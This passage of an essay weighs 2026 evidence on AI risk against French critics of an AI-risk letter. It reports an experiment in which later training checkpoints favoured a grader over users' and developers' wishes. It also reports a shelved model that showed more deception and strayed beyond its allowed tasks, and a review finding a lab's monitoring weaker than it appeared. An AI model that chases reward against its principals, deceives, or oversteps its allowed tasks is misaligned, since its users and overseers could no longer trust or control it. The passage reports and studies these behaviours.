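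There is also experimental evidence about aims. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026), Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, studied reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a grader scores a model's outputs and the model shifts towards whatever scores well. They worked as follows:

1. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run that included no safety training.
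2. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another.
3. They observed which of the two the model's behaviour followed.

The later versions followed the grader more, so training had strengthened a tendency to satisfy the grader even against the wishes of users or developers. The researchers created the conflict themselves, and a finished product also goes through safety training, so the result does not show how often models on sale behave this way. But it is evidence against the claim that a model can only have the aims its users bring to it. "Aim" here means a steady direction in behaviour, which does not require the model to feel or want anything.

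### Critics who fear something else

The philosopher Anne Alombert objects to this sort of vocabulary. In *L’intelligence artificielle peut-elle être collective ?* (2025), she argues that the phrase "artificial intelligence" reflects a wider habit of treating digital products as people. When we speak of smart phones, machine learning and conversational agents, we implicitly credit devices with mental capacities.

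She has a point, and the 2026 test results are full of such words. Laboratories report, for example, that a model "deceives". But users still have the same problem if we restate the finding as "the model produces statements that lead its users to believe something false".

Alombert is at least as worried as the signatories. She asks how digital industries transform our minds and societies, and whether people could produce AI collectively and so escape the hold of private companies that work in secret. In *Aux miroirs de l'Intelligence Artificielle*, Alombert, Verdier and Lemoine (2026) discuss psychological and social changes that a simple list of risks and opportunities would miss. The published conversation opens with Melvin Kranzberg's remark that technology is neither good nor bad, but not neutral either. On that view, a tool with no aims can still change the people who use it, so even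 a sound version of the tool argument would not show that AI is harmless.

Gaspard Koenig, another French critic of the letter, is a liberal philosopher and so closer to Bouzou politically. In *La fin de l'individu* (2019), he treated superintelligence as a fantasy and worried about free will. He thought that people who let algorithms make their everyday choices would gradually lose the habit of choosing. Neither he nor Alombert gives much support to Bouzou's claim that people are too afraid, because they think the signatories feared the wrong thing.

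People can also fear both dangers. Bengio considers the manipulation of public opinion easy to predict, and harm that systems cause despite their programmers' objectives much harder. He wants researchers to study the two together. Choosing between them matters mainly when money or political attention is short.

The French government's AI commission prompted a similar dispute with its March 2024 report, *IA : notre ambition pour la France* ("our ambition for France"), in which it expected neither mass unemployment nor an automatic acceleration of growth. Opponents answered with a counter-report, *IA : nos craintes pour la France* ("our fears for France"). They were replying to the commission, not to Bouzou, so their report isn't evidence of his views.

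### The evidence of 2026

NVO describes the idea that AI could endanger human existence as a belief that research has tirelessly refuted. The best recent evidence does not fully support either side. In October 2026, METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, published a review of Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right.

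Three and a half years after the letter, an outside evaluator with no product to sell judged that a leading company's models posed little immediate danger. This supports people who thought the alarm was premature.

METR attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and gave less credit to safeguards or alignment training. It called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

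The review fits poorly with the theory that companies spread fear to sell their products. In this case the company offered reassurance, and the outside reviewer found its evidence inadequate.

Safety that depends on AI's limited capabilities lasts only as long as those limits, and AI is becoming more capable. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent managed 2.5%. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for its new model, Claude Fable 5.2. The model still fell short on most projects, so its capabilities remain limited, but METR's judgement concerned July and does not necessarily apply to a model released four months later. In November METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they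 had between March 2024 and October 2025.

The other main piece of evidence is OpenAI's decision in September to shelve the planned release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the company did this because the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests. Reuters cited a *Wall Street Journal* report that the model showed more deception and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was allowed to do.

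An optimist can say that the system worked, since OpenAI found the fault and held back a valuable product before customers could use it. That is a reasonable reading, and holding the product back also makes it harder to dismiss the company's warnings as advertising. A pessimist can answer that one of the richest laboratories in the world tried to build a well-behaved model and produced a faulty one. Both are right about the episode, but they disagree about how many such faults the tests miss. OpenAI's decision doesn't show this, because a company can hold back only the models whose faults it has found.
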